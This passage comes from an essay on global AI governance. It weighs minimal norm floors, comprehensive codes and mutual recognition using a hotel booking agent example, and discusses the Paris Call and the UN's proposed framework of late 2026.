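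Leibo and colleagues present their rejection of convergence as a choice of starting point, like the choice between systems of geometry, so a reader who expects people to agree eventually need not adopt it. That reader can still accept a floor for now, because the disagreements currently exist. They also accept that better information can resolve some of these disagreements. Whether six months of logs are enough to trace most faults is largely a factual question, and a country that gets the facts wrong has a weaker claim to deference than one that puts more weight on its guests' privacy.

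A short list of norms is also easier for many countries to accept. Suppose each of 20 countries has a 95% chance of accepting any given norm, decides on each norm independently, and rejects the whole text if it rejects one norm. A floor with three norms would attract about 17 countries ($20 \times 0.95^3$), all eight of the hotel's norms about 13, and a code with 50 clauses only one or two. Real negotiators do better than this with long texts because they can accept a clause they dislike in return for one they want, which is harder to do with a short list.

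### Who decides what is basic

A floor is supposed to contain only what everyone can accept, but its drafters may not know what that is. Leibo and colleagues distinguish "thin" moral principles, which all societies share, from "thick" ones, which belong to a particular culture. They argue that people within a culture cannot reliably tell the two apart, because breaking either brings the same disapproval. If they are right, the drafters of a floor will include some of their own customs because they believe these are universal.

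The norm against bluffing shows how this could happen. Some cultures value bluntness as honesty, while others expect people to be indirect and let each other save face. Suppose a seller's agent answers a low offer with "we will consider it", which everyone in its market understands as a refusal. A drafter from a blunter culture might count it as deception. Both societies agree that agents should be honest, but they would discover their disagreement only when someone applied the rule.

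Short lists are also easy for a small group to write. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* describes the Dumfries House Principles of December 2026, a list of ten commitments to "human-centred" AI. King Charles III had invited interested parties to a meeting in Scotland, and negotiations took about two months. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit known for conferences on UK-US relations, drafted the text, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signed it. The companies are free to make these promises, but if governments later treated the ten commitments as the agreed minimum, a private foundation and the signatory companies would have set that minimum for everyone else.

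The more serious objection to a floor is that it can leave minorities unprotected from local rules. Suppose the floor has no norm on discrimination, and one country lets booking agents turn away guests from a religious minority. The minority can't change that law, and other countries have agreed not to interfere. Leibo and colleagues cite federal enforcement of desegregation in the United States as a case of people obeying a law they disliked because the state could compel them. In much of the South, the local governments that resisted were closer to the people than the federal government was, but they had kept many Black citizens from voting. Local decisions deserve deference only if the people affected have a say in them, and subsidiarity alone doesn't guarantee that. Adding a ban on discrimination to the floor would help, but the countries where it matters most are probably the least likely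 to sign.

Wide compliance with a floor would not show that people see it as legitimate. Leibo and colleagues list coercion, self-interest and inertia, along with perceived legitimacy, as reasons people follow rules. A small seller, for example, may obey the floor because the largest shopping platform requires it.

### One text for everyone

Under a comprehensive code, a guest whom an agent turns away could cite the same clause in every country. The code would also be easier to contest than a minimal floor, because a journalist or an opposition party could read one document instead of comparing 20 national laws and the agreements between them.

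That advantage depends on having someone to complain to. Voters elect the European Parliament, which debated and amended the EU's AI Act, but no global body is elected this way. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu has one vote for about 10,000 people and India has one for 1.4 billion, and delegates answer to governments, some of which hold no free elections. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a UN news report, Secretary-General António Guterres argues that the UN has the legitimacy to lead because it alone represents the whole world. He also admits, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), that global governance institutions, including the UN, still reflect the world of 1945.

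Most countries have had little part in the discussion so far. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no chance to contribute to the rules that affect them. A global code written soon would therefore draw mostly on rules that the EU, China, the United States and a few companies already have. Faveri and colleagues note that copying existing rules simplifies the landscape but further entrenches those rules. They use "harmonization" and "interoperability" interchangeably for the goal of simplification, but the two differ greatly in legitimacy because harmonization takes away a country's power to write a different rule.

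The same words can also protect people unequally. allAfrica cites a brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI, which says that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. An agent that explains a purchase clearly in English might mislead a customer who speaks a creole, even though the same code covers both customers. The brief recommends that countries test AI systems in their own languages. A government that can't afford to do this has to rely on the developer's claim that the code works for its people.

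### Rules from someone else's parliament

Mutual recognition raises a different problem. If Germany admits the hotel's agent because Chile has approved it, people in Germany live with a log rule that Chile's Congress wrote. They can't vote in Chile, and no Chilean politician is likely to lose a seat over harm to a German.

In *Mutual Recognition as a New Mode of Governance*, the political scientist Susanne Schmidt (2007) analyzes mutual recognition as a horizontal transfer of sovereignty. Governments that harmonize a rule give up their own but help write the common one, while governments that recognize each other's rules accept laws they had no part in writing. This loss is easy to overlook because the national law remains in force, though it now binds mainly domestic firms. If German developers must keep logs for 24 months and Chilean developers for only six, the German developers will ask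 their parliament for the shorter period, and German voters may lose the rule they chose even for German agents.

Kalypso Nicolaïdis defends recognition on the condition that governments manage it by comparing the rules beforehand, limiting what recognition covers, monitoring the results and keeping a way out. *Trusting the Poles?* (Nicolaïdis, 2007) discusses a case in which the European Commission seemed to ask for more trust than people had. In 2004 the Commission proposed a directive letting firms offer services in another member state mostly under the law of their home country. Opponents warned of a "Polish plumber" working in France under Polish rules, and the plumber became a symbol in France's 2005 referendum on a European constitution. Lawmakers removed the home-country principle before passing the directive in 2006. AI agents are closer to this case than to Cassis de Dijon, since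 people usually buy an agent's work as a service.

Setting conditions gives the host country's voters some control, because their own parliament decides what to recognize. But the foreign law can change afterward. If 20 regimes recognize one another and each amends its agent rules twice a year, every regime has 38 foreign amendments a year to examine. Germany could recognize a dated version of Chile's law and give itself, say, three months to object before accepting a new version. That would protect German voters but delay recognition of any improvement Chile makes.

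Review afterward is a weaker safeguard because it can take years. Safe Harbour, the first arrangement for sending European data to the United States, lasted 15 years before a court struck it down. A right to refuse is the strongest safeguard, since the host country makes the final decision, but recognition does little for the hotel if every country can refuse its agent for any reason. The compromise from Cassis de Dijon allows refusal only for valid reasons, but it depends on a common court, which Germany and Chile don't have.

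Recognition also has a democratic argument in its favor. Miguel Poiares Maduro, a former advocate general at the EU's Court of Justice, has argued that national lawmakers tend to neglect foreigners whom their rules affect, and that free-movement law can correct this. The French makers of cassis had no vote on the German alcohol rule, and the hotel is in the same position if Germany refuses its agent. This is a good argument for making Germany justify its refusal to the hotel, but it is less helpful to third parties, who never chose to deal with the agent.

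### How much people agree

Recent surveys find that people broadly agree on some general principles for AI but agree much less on how to apply them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries with different political systems and levels of wealth. Participants judged policies whose features varied at random, which let researchers measure how much each feature mattered to them. In all seven countries and every field of application studied, citizens strongly supported regulating AI and put safety ahead of innovation. The strength of these preferences varied by country and field.

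This supports the view that a worldwide floor should aim at safety, but it doesn't show what the floor should contain. Someone can prefer safety to innovation without having chosen between a $100 spending limit and a $500 one. The hotel manager might support strict limits in a survey and then resent being asked for approval ten times in a morning.

*Conditional Values* (2026) used provisional World Values Survey data on 40,960 people in 24 country samples to examine what predicts whether people think AI is good or bad for humanity. Optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor overall and among the strongest in every country. Two countries can share this pattern even if most people in one are optimists and most in the other are not, so it shows less agreement than it might seem to. The link between other values and views of AI varied by group. Secular reasoning went with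 a favorable view of AI among people the study calls secular moderate pluralists. Among those who trust institutions and join civic groups, it seemed to go with an unfavorable view, though the evidence for that was weaker. An argument that persuades one group might therefore put off another.

Questions that force a choice would be more useful to people writing norms, because respondents in an ordinary survey can approve of everything. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and China to imagine a medical, financial or educational setting and choose 11 times between two AI systems with different traits. A version for agents could ask people to choose between one that keeps long logs and one that protects their privacy better, but it would need a better sample. All the participants in the 2025 study were paid online volunteers,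 and the Chinese ones came from a different platform, so a gap between China and the other countries could partly reflect who uses each platform.

The Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey of 25 countries, gives more direct evidence on whom people trust to make the rules. In the median country, 55% of adults trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China. The small gap between the first two figures counts against the idea that only national rules can win people's trust, though several of the 25 countries are EU members, which raises the EU's figure. The low figures for the United States and China suggest that many people would distrust a code that seemed to be written by either country.

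### The Paris Call

Two events in November 2026 show what governments can agree on so far. Both concern frontier models, the most capable AI systems, rather than the everyday conduct of shopping agents, so they are better evidence about governments' consent than about which norms to choose.

On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists the first signatories as six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed. Three large American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, did sign, and so made commitments that their own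 government did not.

The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, test results published in a standard format, and faster warnings about serious incidents, but they set no common limits on risk. Under the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), they will comply with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Each country decides what this requires, as with the norm about banned goods. The word "recognized" also leaves room for mutual recognition. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the signatories did not agree on who decides when it is appropriate. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

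The text's vagueness made it easier to sign. The Dutch government's list, dated a day later, has nine countries, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom added, and nine companies, with Sakana AI no longer listed. By November 23, Macron counted 11 AI leaders and 18 heads of state and government, still under a tenth of the UN's members. The Canadian text calls for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Dutch text adds verification. Either someone changed the text after the first leaders had signed, or one of the governments published the wrong draft.

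Macron also wants to make agreement with the principles a condition for access to markets. That would make the Paris Call much more effective, but it would weaken the consent behind it. A country may set conditions for its own market, but a developer in Chile would have to accept principles that neither it nor its government helped to write, or lose access to that market. The condition would be easier to justify if the principles were specific enough for developers to know what they were accepting.

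### The call from Bridgetown

Two weeks later, Guterres closed a summit in Barbados by asking for a global framework for managing AI risks. An AFP story in The Express Tribune quotes him asking countries to "develop within the next year" such a framework, with independent oversight. But the UN's own report quotes a call to "begin discussions", which a single meeting would satisfy.

The UN report lists shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, safeguards and standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country implement them. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries should agree on "common baselines" for frontier systems and common methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). That sounds more like a floor than a full code, but there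 is no draft yet to settle the question.

| | Paris Call | UN framework |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 18 leaders of countries and 11 AI leaders by November 23 | Open to every UN member |
| Content | Shared evaluation methods, incident warnings and shutdown mechanisms, but no common risk limits | Six headings and no text |
| Consent | Leaders and executives signed for themselves | No country has agreed to anything yet |

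The UN process gives small countries a better chance to influence the text, but it needs the consent of countries that have little reason to give it. AFP calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the UN had not yet chosen a successor when the summit met.

Small countries also want help building AI capacity, which is missing from the Paris Call. The Barbados summit urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South, and participants proposed regional pools of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Such help could make consent more meaningful, because a country with its own experts can judge what it is signing.

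The two meetings also differed on who should be able to stop a dangerous system. In Paris, developers promised mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control". In Bridgetown, someone asked Mottley whether Barbados should have its own "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and whether the company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. Mottley said yes to both, and wanted the switch to be a condition of sale. Nearly every government could sign a norm requiring only that somebody be able to stop an agent, but Barbados might then not learn until an emergency that the switch belongs to a company abroad.
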